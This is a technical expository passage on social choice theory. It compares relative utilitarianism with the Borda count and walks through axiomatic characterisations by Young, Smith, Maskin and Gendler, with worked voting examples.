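D'Aspremont and Gevers think relative utilitarianism "seems to fare better" with the cake, because rescaling keeps the curvature of people's utility functions. The table only partly supports this. The middle division wins because of this curvature. Moving from a share of 0.001 to 0.1 takes the first person 81 per cent of the way from worst to best, while the other two keep 71 per cent of their range. If utility were equal to the size of a person's share, the rescaled sums would be 2.00, 1.67 and 1.00, and relative utilitarianism would agree with the Borda count.

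Even with logarithmic utility, relative utilitarianism ranks the division that nearly starves the first person above the nearly equal one, by 2 to 1. The result doesn't depend on the logarithm, because on any such list the most unequal division is best for two people and worst for one, so it scores 2, and the most equal division scores 1. With only those two divisions available, relative utilitarianism is majority voting. The first person's logarithmic utilities span 5.70 units and those of the others only 0.36, so rescaling makes a unit of utility for a richer person count 16 times as much as a unit for the poor one.

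If the list also includes three divisions that each give a different person 0.998 of the cake and the others 0.001 each, everyone's utilities span the same range. Relative utilitarianism then gives the same order as the utilitarian sum, with the nearly equal division first. The Borda count improves much less, because the two more unequal of the original divisions tie with 9 points, still ahead of the nearly equal one with 8.

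Adding the three divisions has changed the winner from 0.1 to 0.3, although the added divisions score lowest, with a total of 1 each against about 2.5 for the winner. Arrow objected to relative utilitarianism because even an alternative that everyone considers worst can change which one ranks first. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection loses its force if people's preferences are fixed and the list already contains the worst outcome imaginable for everyone. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the main axiomatic defence of the rule assumes such a list, with each person's best and worst alternatives on it.

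That defence comes from Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They let people and the planner rank lotteries over the alternatives, and assume that everyone maximises expected utility. The economist John Harsanyi had argued in 1955 that such a planner must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, provided the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is. His conditions leave the weights open. Börgers and Choo observe in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) that a planner could still give almost no weight to someone with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual.

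Dhillon and Mertens settle the weights with strong Pareto, anonymity, a technical continuity condition and two further axioms. The first, consistency, applies when someone who was indifferent to everything acquires preferences but remains indifferent between x and y. If x was socially ranked at least as high as y before the change, it must still be afterwards. The second, independence of redundant alternatives, replaces IIA. An alternative is redundant if there is a single lottery over the others that everyone finds exactly as good. The social ranking of the others must not depend on people's preferences about a redundant alternative, as long as it stays redundant.

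Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows with a small example what this weaker axiom makes possible. One person's utilities from f, g and h are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Arrow's IIA requires the same social ranking for every α, because neither person's ranking changes. Yet it seems sensible to put h last when α is close to 0 and first when it is close to 1. Relative utilitarianism does so, since the totals are 1, 1 and 2α. The Borda count also violates IIA, but it gives each alternative two points whatever α is.

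The Borda count violates the weaker axiom too. Suppose the nine voters have equal-step utilities and the list also contains d and e. If everyone finds d and e as good as two different lotteries between b and c, b beats a by 25 points to 20. Suppose instead that everyone finds d as good as a 60 per cent chance of a and a 40 per cent chance of c, and e as good as a 70 per cent chance of a and a 30 per cent chance of c. Then a beats b by 20 to 19. Relative utilitarianism ranks b above a in both cases, because a redundant alternative is never better than someone's best or worse than their worst.

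The planner could rescale over the alternatives currently available or over all possible alternatives. Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive both versions in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* by splitting Arrow's requirement into two parts. The first forbids the planner to use preferences about unavailable alternatives, and the second forbids the ranking of two alternatives to depend on which others are available. Relaxing the second part leads to rescaling over what is available, which gives 0.1 for the original cake. Relaxing the first leads to rescaling over everything possible, which gives 0.3 if the three extreme divisions are possible but not available.

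An example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce favours the wider scale. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 each under y. A fifth child dies of an illness under x and recovers under y. If utilities are rescaled over x and y alone, relative utilitarianism chooses x by 4 to 1. The wider scale also includes four conceivable but unavailable alternatives, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. Losing one toy then barely lowers a child's rescaled utility, so relative utilitarianism chooses y, with a total close to 5, over x, with a total of 4.

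Considering the wider context does not solve this problem for the Borda count. Suppose the fifth child also finds y slightly worse than being healthy with 1,001 toys, and that tied alternatives share the points for their places. Each child then ranks y second to last, just above their own death, and gives it one point. Alternative y comes last of the six with 5 points, while x and the four other alternatives in which a child dies get 14 each.

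Relative utilitarianism still needs a moral premise. Karni and Weymark (2024), who derive the rule from different axioms in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, describe the scale from 0 to 1 as a normative judgement that treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do. They compare this judgement to the assumption that every step between neighbouring places in a ranking is worth the same to everyone. Relative utilitarianism assumes this only about the distance from top to bottom, while the Borda count also assumes it about every step in between. This is a good reason to prefer relative utilitarianism when the planner knows people's utilities from lotteries, but a planner who knows only their rankings can't use it.

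### Voting and social evaluation

The verdict in the 2002 survey depends on a distinction between making a decision together and judging which outcome is best. D'Aspremont and Gevers argue that a voting procedure in politics must accept people's preferences as they are, including spiteful ones, and that people may misreport them. The result is often a compromise. An ethical observer, such as a citizen working out which policy would be best, can look at what each policy does to people and draw on outside information, and so can see that the first person is getting a thousandth of the cake.

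The economist Abram Bergson held that a public official's task is to carry out other citizens' values, as combined by some rule for collective decisions. Arrow agreed that his own framework suited this task. Such an official might reasonably use the Borda count without claiming that the winner is best for society.

The same person can take both points of view. D'Aspremont and Gevers see "nothing schizophrenic" in approving of a voting procedure while objecting morally to a law it produces. A procedure usually outlasts any particular law, and it has to work when people have reasons to misreport their preferences. An observer forming a private judgement can largely ignore this problem.

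They therefore do not rule out the Borda count as a constitutional rule, and they call it promising in their conclusion. But the 1977 theorem cannot be the reason, because it excludes voting rules from its scope and the Borda count fails one of its axioms. For an axiomatic argument for rules that add up points, they cite a 1975 characterisation by the economist Peyton Young.

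## Which axioms single out scoring rules and the Borda count?

Young's 1975 theorem concerns what should happen when separate groups of voters merge. If two branches of a club both elect x under some rule, it would be odd for the same rule to elect y when the club counts all the ballots together. Young, and J. H. Smith two years earlier, showed that forbidding such reversals leads almost directly to rules that add up points. Their theorems use only rankings and let the number of voters vary, whereas d'Aspremont and Gevers kept the society fixed and varied people's utilities.

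### Merging electorates

Young's rule takes a preference profile without ties, from any finite number of voters, and returns one or more winners. His theorem uses four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchanging rankings between voters does not change the winners. |
| Neutrality | Renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames the winners in the same way. |
| Reinforcement | If two separate groups have any winners in common, the merged group elects exactly those common winners. |
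| Continuity | If x is the only winner in one group, x is also the only winner when enough copies of that group join any other group. |

A rule satisfies all four axioms exactly when it awards fixed points for each place and elects whichever alternatives have the highest total. Smith's version covers rules that return a social ranking, so reinforcement applies to pairs of alternatives. If both groups rank x at least as high as y, the merged group must do so too, and must rank x strictly higher if either group does.

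The four axioms allow some perverse rules. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018) point out in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* that Young's scoring rules can give more points for a lower place than for a higher one, and that preventing this requires a version of the Pareto principle.

Continuity excludes rules that use one set of points only to break ties in another. Suppose a rule elects the alternative with the most first places and looks at second places only if there is a tie. Two voters with the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a elect b, because a and b have one first place each and only b also has a second place. If a third voter who ranks a first joins them, a wins, and a still wins however many copies of the original pair are added.

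Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because their totals add when two groups merge. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, presents a proof of the converse for social rankings. Take two alternatives, a and b. If they occupy each place equally often, the axioms imply that they tie, so their order can depend only on how many more times a comes first than b, how many more times it comes second, and so on. By reinforcement, merging two profiles that rank a above b gives another that does the same. The profiles that favour a therefore form a convex region, and those that favour b form its mirror image. A flat boundary separates the two regions, and its equation sets a weighted sum of these differences equal to zero. The weights are the points for each place, and neutrality makes them the same for every pair.

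This explains why a rule should add up points but not how many points each place should earn. Plurality rule and squared Borda points satisfy the same axioms as the Borda count.

### Where the equal steps come from

Young had already shown in 1974 that two further axioms, faithfulness and cancellation, determine the points given to each rank. Faithfulness requires that a lone voter's first choice be the only winner. Cancellation requires that all the alternatives tie if every head-to-head vote is a tie. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both of these axioms along with neutrality and reinforcement. Young did not need to assume anonymity or continuity, because they follow from these four.

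Cancellation requires all alternatives to tie when every head-to-head vote is tied, which forces a scoring rule to have equal steps between places. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. Every head-to-head vote is 1 to 1, so all three alternatives must tie. If a first place earns one point, a last place none and a middle place s, then a and c score 1 and b scores 2s, so s must be one half. Plurality rule puts b last here, while a rule that gives one point for every place except the last puts b first. Both rules treat voters equally (anonymity) and alternatives equally (neutrality), so these two axioms don't guarantee equal steps.

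For longer rankings, the same conclusion follows from an axiom in Kelly and Qi (2018), *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*. Suppose Ann ranks x immediately above y, Ben ranks y immediately above x, and both of them swap the two. No head-to-head total changes, and balancedness requires that the winners not change either. Now suppose Ann's pair is at the top of her ranking and Ben's is at the bottom of his. Then x loses the difference in points between first and second place, and gains the difference between second-to-last and last place. Unless these differences are equal, the swap changes x's total, and with suitable ballots from other voters it can change the winner. The same argument applies wherever the pairs are in the two rankings, so every step must be worth the same number of points.

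Apart from changes of scale, the Borda count is the only scoring rule that depends only on pairwise margins, the number of votes by which one alternative beats another head to head. Any other scoring rule can give different results for two profiles with identical margins.

This property gives the Borda count some appeal even to supporters of majority voting. An alternative that loses every head-to-head vote gets less than half of the votes in each, so its Borda score is below average and it cannot win. Merlin credits Smith, and Fishburn and Gehrlein, with proving that no other scoring rule always avoids electing such an alternative. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) describes Van Newenhizen's result that, among scoring rules, the Borda count agrees with majority voting in the largest proportion of profiles.

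### How the proof works

The first step is to show that the winners depend only on the head-to-head margins. Suppose two separate groups, P and Q, have the same margins. Let R be a third group whose ballots are those of P reversed. In P and R together every head-to-head vote is a tie, so by cancellation all the alternatives win. The same is true of Q and R together. By reinforcement, adding Q and R to P leaves P's winners unchanged, and adding P and R to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both additions produce the same merged group, so P and Q must have the same winners. Exchanging rankings between voters doesn't affect any margin, so anonymity follows without being assumed.

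The next step removes cycles. Three voters with the rankings a, c, b; c, b, a; and b, a, c put each alternative first once, second once and last once, so all three alternatives tie by neutrality. Adding these voters to any electorate therefore leaves the winners unchanged, by reinforcement. But it changes the margins, because b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by 2 to 1.

Three copies of the nine-voter profile have the same winners as one copy, with margins three times as large. Adding five trios then gives these margins:

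| | a over b | a over c | b over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine voters | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Three copies | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Five trios | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Total | −2 | 8 | 10 |

Now b beats both of its rivals. The last step is to rebuild these margins from pairs of voters who agree only on which alternative is worst. For example, the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c both put c last, and swapping a and b leaves the pair unchanged. By neutrality, the winners must be a and b, c alone, or all three. Reversing both ballots puts c first on each, so by faithfulness and reinforcement the reversed pair elects c alone. If c were also a winner for the original pair, then by reinforcement the two pairs together would elect c alone. But cancellation requires them to produce a tie between all three, so the original pair must elect a and b.

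Five pairs that put c last and one that puts a last together have the margins in the bottom row. The first five elect a and b, and the sixth elects b and c. The only common winner is b, so b wins by reinforcement.

The Borda scores are 11 for b, 10 for a and 6 for c, so five and one are also the number of points by which c and a trail b. In general, the number of groups that put an alternative last is proportional to how far it trails the highest Borda score, so only alternatives with the highest score survive every group. The argument is the same with more than three alternatives, except that showing that a cycle among three of them leaves all of them tied takes a little more work.

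### The Condorcet-minded objection

The proof turns a narrow win for a over b into a loss by adding ballots that supposedly favour no one. A supporter of Condorcet will object to this step. Adding two trios of these ballots to those of the original nine voters is enough to show the conflict.

| Voters | Head-to-head result | Condorcet's choice | Borda's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine | a beats b 5–4 and c 5–4 | a | b |
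| The six in the two trios | b beats a, a beats c, c beats b, all 4–2 | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| All fifteen | b beats a 8–7 and c 9–6 | b | b |

If the nine voters elect *a*, reinforcement requires all fifteen to elect *a*, because *a* is the only winner the two groups share. So no neutral and anonymous rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy reinforcement.

The objection is that the six voters prefer b to a by 4 to 2, and the alternatives tie among them only because their majority preferences form a cycle. Once the other nine voters have broken the cycle by helping to defeat c, there is a good reason to use the six voters' preference between a and b. The problem arises when reinforcement treats a tie caused by a cycle as if it were indifference. Cancellation alone does not cause it, since Copeland's method, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head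 victories, satisfies cancellation.

The reply is that the six ballots treat the three alternatives identically. They support b over a exactly as strongly as they support a over c and c over b, so it is strange for them to change the winner from a to b. Skowron and colleagues defend reinforcement more generally by arguing that rejecting it would mean treating large and small societies differently. This goes too far, since Condorcet's criterion is the same for an electorate of any size and copying every ballot never changes its result. The dispute is only about whether a majority for b over a still counts when it is part of a cycle.

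A Condorcet supporter can also keep a different form of reinforcement, which applies to complete rankings. Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that Kemeny's rule satisfies it. This rule selects the ranking, or rankings, with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one for each pair of alternatives that a voter orders differently. For the nine voters, it selects abc. For the six, it selects their own three rankings, acb, cba and bac, which tie. The two groups share no selected ranking, so this form of the axiom does not restrict the result for the merged group, which is bac. *Consistent ranking* derives both Smith's scoring rules and Kemeny's rule from one theorem with mild conditions on merging electorates and on changing the list of alternatives. The appeal of reinforcement is therefore not enough to favour the Borda count.

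Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, show more precisely where Borda and Condorcet disagree. If two alternatives are next to each other in every ranking, the Borda count and a majority vote put them in the same order. Their axiom for the Borda count covers a slightly harder case, where other alternatives come between the two, but only in the rankings of voters on one side. Each alternative in between then counts as one extra vote for that side. Among the nine voters, c comes between a and b only for the two who rank b, c, a, so a gets five votes, while b gets four plus two extra. The only reason to put b above a is that c's position on those two ballots counts as two extra votes. Anyone who thinks a should win will therefore reject the axiom, which Barberà and Bossert call "transparent and natural".

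In 1958 the economist Duncan Black proposed a compromise that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. In the example, Black's rule gives the same results as Condorcet's criterion, so it also violates reinforcement.

### The connection with theorems about utility

Chebotarev and Shamis survey more than forty characterisations of rules based on scores, and tabulate those that start from rankings alongside those that start from utilities. They call the utilitarian sum the counterpart of the Borda count. Maskin's 1978 theorem and the results of Young and Smith have a similar structure:

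| | From utilities | From rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms that lead to adding | IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity | Anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity |
| Rule so far | Add up g(u) for some increasing function g | Add up some number of points for each place |
| Axiom that makes the steps equal | CC | Cancellation |
| Result | Utilitarian sum | Borda count |

Reinforcement appears in the right-hand column instead of IIA because dividing rankings by alternative loses information. Separate rankings of a against b and of c against d don't reveal whether anyone prefers a to c, whereas a planner who learns everyone's utilities from a and b, and later from c and d, can combine them to recover the full profile. Dividing the voters into groups loses nothing, since each voter's ranking stays whole. Chebotarev and Shamis conclude that axioms about merging electorates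 are more appropriate for rankings.

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz's *Social welfare functions based on individual rankings* (1952) is one of the earliest papers in the survey's table. It belongs to the utility family, although the utilities may be whole-number levels. As Chebotarev and Shamis state the result, strong Pareto, anonymity and independence of individual zeros together require a planner to rank lists of such numbers by their sums. Independence of individual zeros means that adding the same constant to one person's numbers for every alternative doesn't change the social ranking.

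With whole-number levels, anonymity implies that giving Ann 1 and Ben 0 is as good as giving Ann 0 and Ben 1. If 5 is added to Ann's level and 2 to Ben's in both cases, (6, 2) must be as good as (5, 3). One level for Ann is therefore worth one level for Ben, whatever levels they start from. In this theorem, counting levels replaces comparing gains. If the levels are places in a ranking, the total is a Borda score, but the axioms do not establish that a level represents the same amount of welfare for both people.

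Independence of individual zeros applies to utility levels rather than places in a ranking, so, like IOU, it does not restrict how a planner treats Borda points. John Duggan's unpublished *Axioms for Committee Design* (1993) supplies what Chebotarev and Shamis call "a rank version of independence of the individual zeros". The natural translation is that if one voter moves x and y the same number of places in the same direction, the social order of x and y should stay the same.

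Squared points violate this. Suppose Ann ranks x, y, z and Ben ranks z, y, x. With 4, 1 and 0 points, x beats y 4 to 2. If Ann moves z to the top, x and y each drop one place in her ranking, and their totals tie at 1. With Borda points, x and y tie before and after the move.

Duggan combines the axiom with neutrality, anonymity and the weak form of Pareto to derive a version of the Borda count that allows ties in individual rankings. This version gives an alternative one point for each alternative a voter ranks strictly below it, counting unavailable alternatives too. So if c becomes unavailable, a voter who ranks b, c, a still gives b two more points than a. Points therefore don't change with the set of available alternatives, which avoids one objection to treating them as utilities. But someone has to decide what belongs in the full set of alternatives, and adding one to it can still change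 the gap between b and a.

Peter Gärdenfors had reached the Borda count by a similar route in 1973. In the survey's account, he assumes that each ballot gives every alternative a number and that society adds the numbers. To neutrality and weak Pareto he adds strong positional independence, under which a voter can move a third alternative z without affecting the social order of x and y, as long as z is not between them before or after the move. If z goes from the top of a three-place ranking to the bottom, x and y rise from second and third to first and second. The gap in score between first and second must therefore equal the gap between second and third. Maskin's modified IIA is closely related to this axiom, but his theorem does not assume that scores are added.

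Duggan's and Gärdenfors's theorems use an exchange rate between places instead of a comparison of utilities. Moving x up past one alternative on Ann's ballot offsets moving it down past one on Ben's.

### Do these axioms say anything about welfare?

Utilitarians have a reason to accept reinforcement, because if total utility is higher under x than under y in both the north and the south, it is higher in the whole club. They have no such reason to accept cancellation. Suppose two voters with opposite rankings, a, b, c and c, b, a, each get 10 from their first choice and 0 from their last. If both get 9 from b, total utility is 10 for a, 18 for b and 10 for c. If both get 1 from b, the totals are 10, 2 and 10. Cancellation requires a three-way tie in both cases. Kelly and Qi describe balancedness as an equity condition that treats voters, alternatives and differences of position evenly to some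 extent. It concerns how ballots should offset one another, and would be just as plausible if we knew that everyone found their second choice nearly as good as their first.

Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, single out the Borda count using monotonicity in place of faithfulness. Monotonicity is roughly the condition that an alternative benefits when a voter moves it up. They do not require individual preferences to be transitive, so a voter may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No utility function fits these preferences, because a's utility would have to be higher than itself. The Borda count still gives each alternative one point from this voter, because each wins one pairwise comparison.

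The survey also includes a characterisation by Farkas and Nitzan that interprets Borda scores without reference to welfare. The Borda winner is the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives on the ballots to become everyone's first choice. Among the nine voters, b needs 7 swaps, a needs 8 and c needs 12.

Some utilities always make the Borda ranking utilitarian, but this is a weak result. Peter Fishburn's *Preferences, Summation, and Social Welfare Functions* (1969) gives the exact condition under which a social ranking matches the sum of some utilities that fit everyone's individual ranking. The condition extends unanimity and does not require measuring utility. For the nine voters, the Borda ranking b, a, c meets the condition with equal-step utilities, but the majority ranking a, b, c also meets it, with utilities in which the five majority voters find b far worse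 than a.

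## Can a ranking reveal how strongly a voter prefers one alternative?

Many sets of utilities fit any one ranking, but the ranking may still be evidence about which are likely. Maskin uses this idea to argue for the Borda count in his February 2025 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. He argues that Arrow's IIA is too strict because it forbids a voting rule from using such evidence. He replaces IIA with a weaker axiom and proves that only the Borda count satisfies it together with some conditions that almost every voting rule meets.

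### Spoilers and the case for relaxing IIA

Maskin thinks IIA has a good purpose, which is to stop a third candidate from spoiling an election. He adapts an example from the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Plurality rule elects Trump, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25 per cent who rank Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would win with 60 per cent of the first places. No one would have changed how they rank Kasich against Trump, so under IIA Rubio's position cannot affect which of them ranks higher.

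But IIA also applies when no one is splitting the vote. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 55 rank y, x, z. The other 45 start with the ranking x, z, y and then move z to the bottom. The Borda scores are:

| Ranking of the 45 | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 145 | 110 | 45 |
| x, y, z | 145 | 155 | 0 |

Moving z puts y ahead of x, which violates IIA because every voter still ranks x and y as before. Yet z doesn't take first place from x or y on any ballot. Maskin argues that z's position is useful evidence of how strongly voters prefer one to the other. The 45 probably see a larger difference between x and y when they put z between them than when they put z last.

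### Why a gap with something in it is probably larger

To make this precise, Maskin imagines a spectator who sees a voter's ranking but not the voter's utilities. An unknown probability distribution generates the utilities from x, y and z. Maskin assumes that it is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the names of the alternatives leaves every probability the same. Utilities of 10 from x, 6 from y and 0 from z are then exactly as likely as 0 from x, 10 from y and 6 from z. It follows that

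E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given z between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given z not between them ].

For the proof, take any three utilities r > t > s. Exchangeability makes the six ways of assigning them to x, y and z equally likely. If z gets the middle value t, the gap between x and y is r − s. If z gets the lowest value, the gap is r − t, and if z gets the highest, it is t − s. The gap is largest with z in the middle whatever the three values are, so it is also largest on average.

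The inequality shows that the gap is larger but not by how much. With three alternatives, the same argument gives the exact ratio. The two smaller gaps, r − t and t − s, add up to the larger one, and z is as likely to be above both x and y as below both. So the expected gap is exactly twice as large when z lies between x and y as when it does not, and so is the difference in Borda points.

This supports equal steps only if we ignore whether z is above or below the other two. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the gap between neighbours is 1 when z is last and 9 when z is first, and only the average is 5. Maskin replies that a spectator who knows nothing more about the distribution cannot tell which of these gaps is larger. But in an earlier draft, *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (2022), he assumed that the utilities were independent draws from one distribution, and suggested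 that the spectator could learn this distribution from survey data. Someone with that data could find that second choices tend to be nearly as good as first choices, which would be a reason to abandon equal steps.

The exact ratio also no longer holds when there is a fourth alternative. Suppose a voter's utilities are 10, 9, 1 and 0, in an order the spectator doesn't know. The average gap is 3.3 between neighbouring alternatives, 9 between alternatives with one other in between, and 10 between those with two. The first alternative in between adds 5.7 to the expected gap and the second adds only 1, whereas the Borda count adds one point for each.

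### Modified IIA and Maskin's theorem

Under Maskin's weaker axiom, modified IIA, the social order of x and y must be the same in two profiles if each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. The axiom allows the reversal in the 45/55 example because the 45 voters rank one alternative between x and y before the change and none after it.

Modified IIA still excludes plurality rule, since Rubio is not between Kasich and Trump on the ballots that change. It also excludes runoffs between the two candidates with the most first-place votes. Suppose the second and third groups in the primary have 35 and 25 per cent of the voters instead. Kasich then misses the runoff, where Trump beats Rubio. If the second group moves Rubio to the bottom, however, Kasich wins outright.

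Maskin concludes that modified IIA is strong enough to prevent spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly. His spoiler is a candidate who changes the result when some voters move that candidate from last place to first. He also treats a candidate whom everyone ranks last as equivalent to one who isn't running, so y wins the 45/55 election if z stays out, and x wins if z enters and the 45 rank z second. Many people would say that z had spoiled the election for y. Because an extra candidate can change the result in this way, parties have a reason to plant them.

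The theorem assumes that individual ballots have no ties and that there is a continuum of voters, so that only the share of voters with each ranking matters. The Borda count is the only social welfare function that satisfies the following seven axioms. Maskin shows that none is redundant by giving, for each axiom, a rule that violates only that axiom.

| Axiom | Requirement | Rule that violates only this axiom |
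|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Every profile leads to a social ranking. | Majority rule, which can go round in a cycle |
| Modified IIA | As above. | Instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Exchanging rankings between voters changes nothing. | A Borda count that gives some voters more weight |
| Neutrality | Renaming the alternatives renames them in the result. | A Borda count with a bonus for one alternative |
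| Positive responsiveness | If x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the result, and any tie between them breaks in favour of x. | A tie between all alternatives, whatever the votes |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups reach the same social ranking, without ties, its top alternative also comes top when they merge. | The cycle-weighted rule described below |
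| Continuity | If x ranks at least as high as y in profiles as close as we like to a given one, it does so in that profile too. | A rule that differs from the Borda count only at certain ties |

Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness come from Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that satisfies all three. Ranking consistency, which Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule both satisfy, is much weaker than the reinforcement axiom in Young's theorems. Reinforcement excludes Condorcet methods from Young's theorems at the outset, whereas in Maskin's theorem it is modified IIA that excludes them.

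### How the proof uses Condorcet cycles

Suppose the voters in a society use only the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, which form a Condorcet cycle. If a third of the voters have each ranking, majority rule puts x above y, y above z and z above x.

Under Maskin's axioms, x and y must tie in this case. Suppose x ranked above y. If we rename x as y, y as z and z as x on every ballot, then by neutrality y must rank above z in the new result. But the renamed ballots are the same three rankings in the same proportions, so by anonymity the result is unchanged, and y also ranked above z in the original. Renaming again shows that z ranked above x. The social ranking would then put x above y, y above z and z above x, which is impossible. The same argument rules out y ranking above x.

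Voters who rank x, y, z and those who rank z, x, y all put x one place above y. Under modified IIA, only their combined share matters, so x and y tie whenever that share is two thirds, however it divides between the two rankings. By positive responsiveness, x ranks above y if the share is larger and below y if it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result because each of these voters gives x one more point than y, while everyone else gives y two more points than x, so the scores are equal when the first group is twice as large as the second.

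In this society the order of x and y on a ballot determines how many places apart they are, because x is always either one place above y or two places below it. Modified IIA is therefore equivalent to Arrow's IIA here, and the Borda count satisfies both. According to *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024), the Borda count satisfies Arrow's IIA only when the permitted rankings have a hierarchical form of this cyclic structure, apart from dictatorial cases.

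For all other profiles with three alternatives, Maskin sorts the voters into four groups, according to whether they rank x one or two places above or below y. Whenever x and y have equal Borda scores, the electorate is a mixture of simpler electorates in which symmetry forces a tie. In some of these, equal numbers of voters have equal and opposite gaps between x and y. In the others, one voter with a gap of two places offsets two voters with a gap of one place in the other direction, as in the cycle.

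Maskin uses ranking consistency to merge these simpler electorates. It applies only to rankings without ties, so he first changes a few ballots in each electorate so that each electorate ranks x first, y second and z third. The merged electorate must then put x first. If he changes a few ballots the other way, it must put y first. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that x and y must tie. Positive responsiveness then extends the result from ties to every other profile.

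Of the nine voters from earlier, the majority of five rank a one place above b. Four of them offset the two voters who rank b two places above a. That leaves one majority voter against two who rank b one place above a, so b scores higher.

A supporter of Condorcet can object well before the end of the proof. If two voters rank x, y, z and one ranks y, z, x, then x and y must tie, even though x beats both rivals by two to one. Modified IIA forces this result by carrying the tie over from the cycle to a profile without one.

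### Which axioms are needed?

In the 2022 draft, Maskin acknowledged that an earlier version of the proof had used ranking consistency without stating it, and that the mathematician Gabriel Gendler had found a rule showing that the theorem fails without that condition. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, describes such rules for three alternatives. They satisfy unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto principle, but differ from the Borda count.

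Gendler divides the six possible rankings of x, y and z into two cycles. One contains xyz, yzx and zxy, and the other contains their reversals. His rule calculates the difference between the Borda scores of x and y separately for the voters in each cycle. It multiplies each difference by the sum of 2 and that cycle's share of the electorate, then adds the results, so the cycle with more voters gets slightly more weight. The rule is compatible with modified IIA because the gap between x and y on a ballot shows which cycle the ballot belongs to.

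In Gendler's example, 19 voters rank x one place above y, 8 rank y two places above x, and 4 rank y one place above x. The Borda count puts y ahead by one point, with 16 + 4 = 20 points to 19. But the first two groups belong to one cycle, where x leads by 3 points, and the last 4 voters belong to another, where y leads by 4. Gendler's rule weights these leads, giving 3 × (2 + 27/31) ≈ 8.61 for x and 4 × (2 + 4/31) ≈ 8.52 for y, so it puts x ahead.

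The rule can violate ranking consistency because its weights depend on the composition of the electorate. The first column below is three copies of Gendler's example, with z's position filled in.

| Ranking | First electorate | Second electorate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 57 | 4 | 61 |
| y, z, x | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| y, x, z | 12 | 51 | 63 |
| x, z, y | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Result under Gendler's rule | x, y, z | x, y, z | y, x, z |

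Each electorate has 81 voters in one cycle and 12 in the other, but the two electorates differ in which cycle is larger. In the merged electorate each cycle has 93 voters, so the weights are equal and the rule agrees with the Borda count, which puts y first by 251 points to 245.

The example proves that modified IIA and May's axioms do not by themselves imply the Borda count when there are three alternatives, although it is hard to see why anyone would weight the cycles this way.

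Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (revised November 2025) that, with four or more alternatives, unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle are enough to single out the Borda count. Neither ranking consistency nor continuity is needed. For a finite electorate, the first four axioms leave only the Borda count, its reverse and a permanent tie between all alternatives, and the Pareto principle excludes the last two.

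A fourth alternative matters because the gap between x and y then reveals less about the rest of the ballot. The rankings x, y, z, w and x, y, w, z both put x one place above y, so under modified IIA a rule must treat them the same when it compares x with y, even though they order z and w differently. Longer rankings also allow a greater number of symmetrical profiles that show how gaps offset one another. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives x, w, z, y; z, w, y, x; and y, w, x, z. Since x, y and z each occupy first, third and last place once, in a cyclic pattern, they must tie. One voter ranks x three places above y, while the others rank y one and two places above x. A gap of three therefore offsets a gap of one plus a gap of two.

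Maskin asked whether his theorem extends to a finite number of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) shows that it does if a new axiom replaces continuity. The axiom requires that the rule not be overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences. Maskin reports that Jeremiah Kim, in a 2023 Harvard thesis, extended the theorem to ballots with ties when there are three alternatives. Maskin left open whether a similar theorem holds for rules that only select a winner.

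### From places to welfare

The argument about intensity gives a reason to let z's position affect the order of x and y, but it does not settle how large the effect should be. Modified IIA does not require any effect, since majority rule ignores z and still satisfies the axiom wherever it produces a ranking. The proof of the theorem determines the size of the effect by treating the rankings in a cycle symmetrically, without using utilities.

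The axioms can therefore require a tie between alternatives whose total utilities are far apart, as cancellation does. If two voters rank x, y, z and one ranks y, z, x, then x and y must tie, whether all three voters find their second choice nearly as good as their first or barely better than their last.

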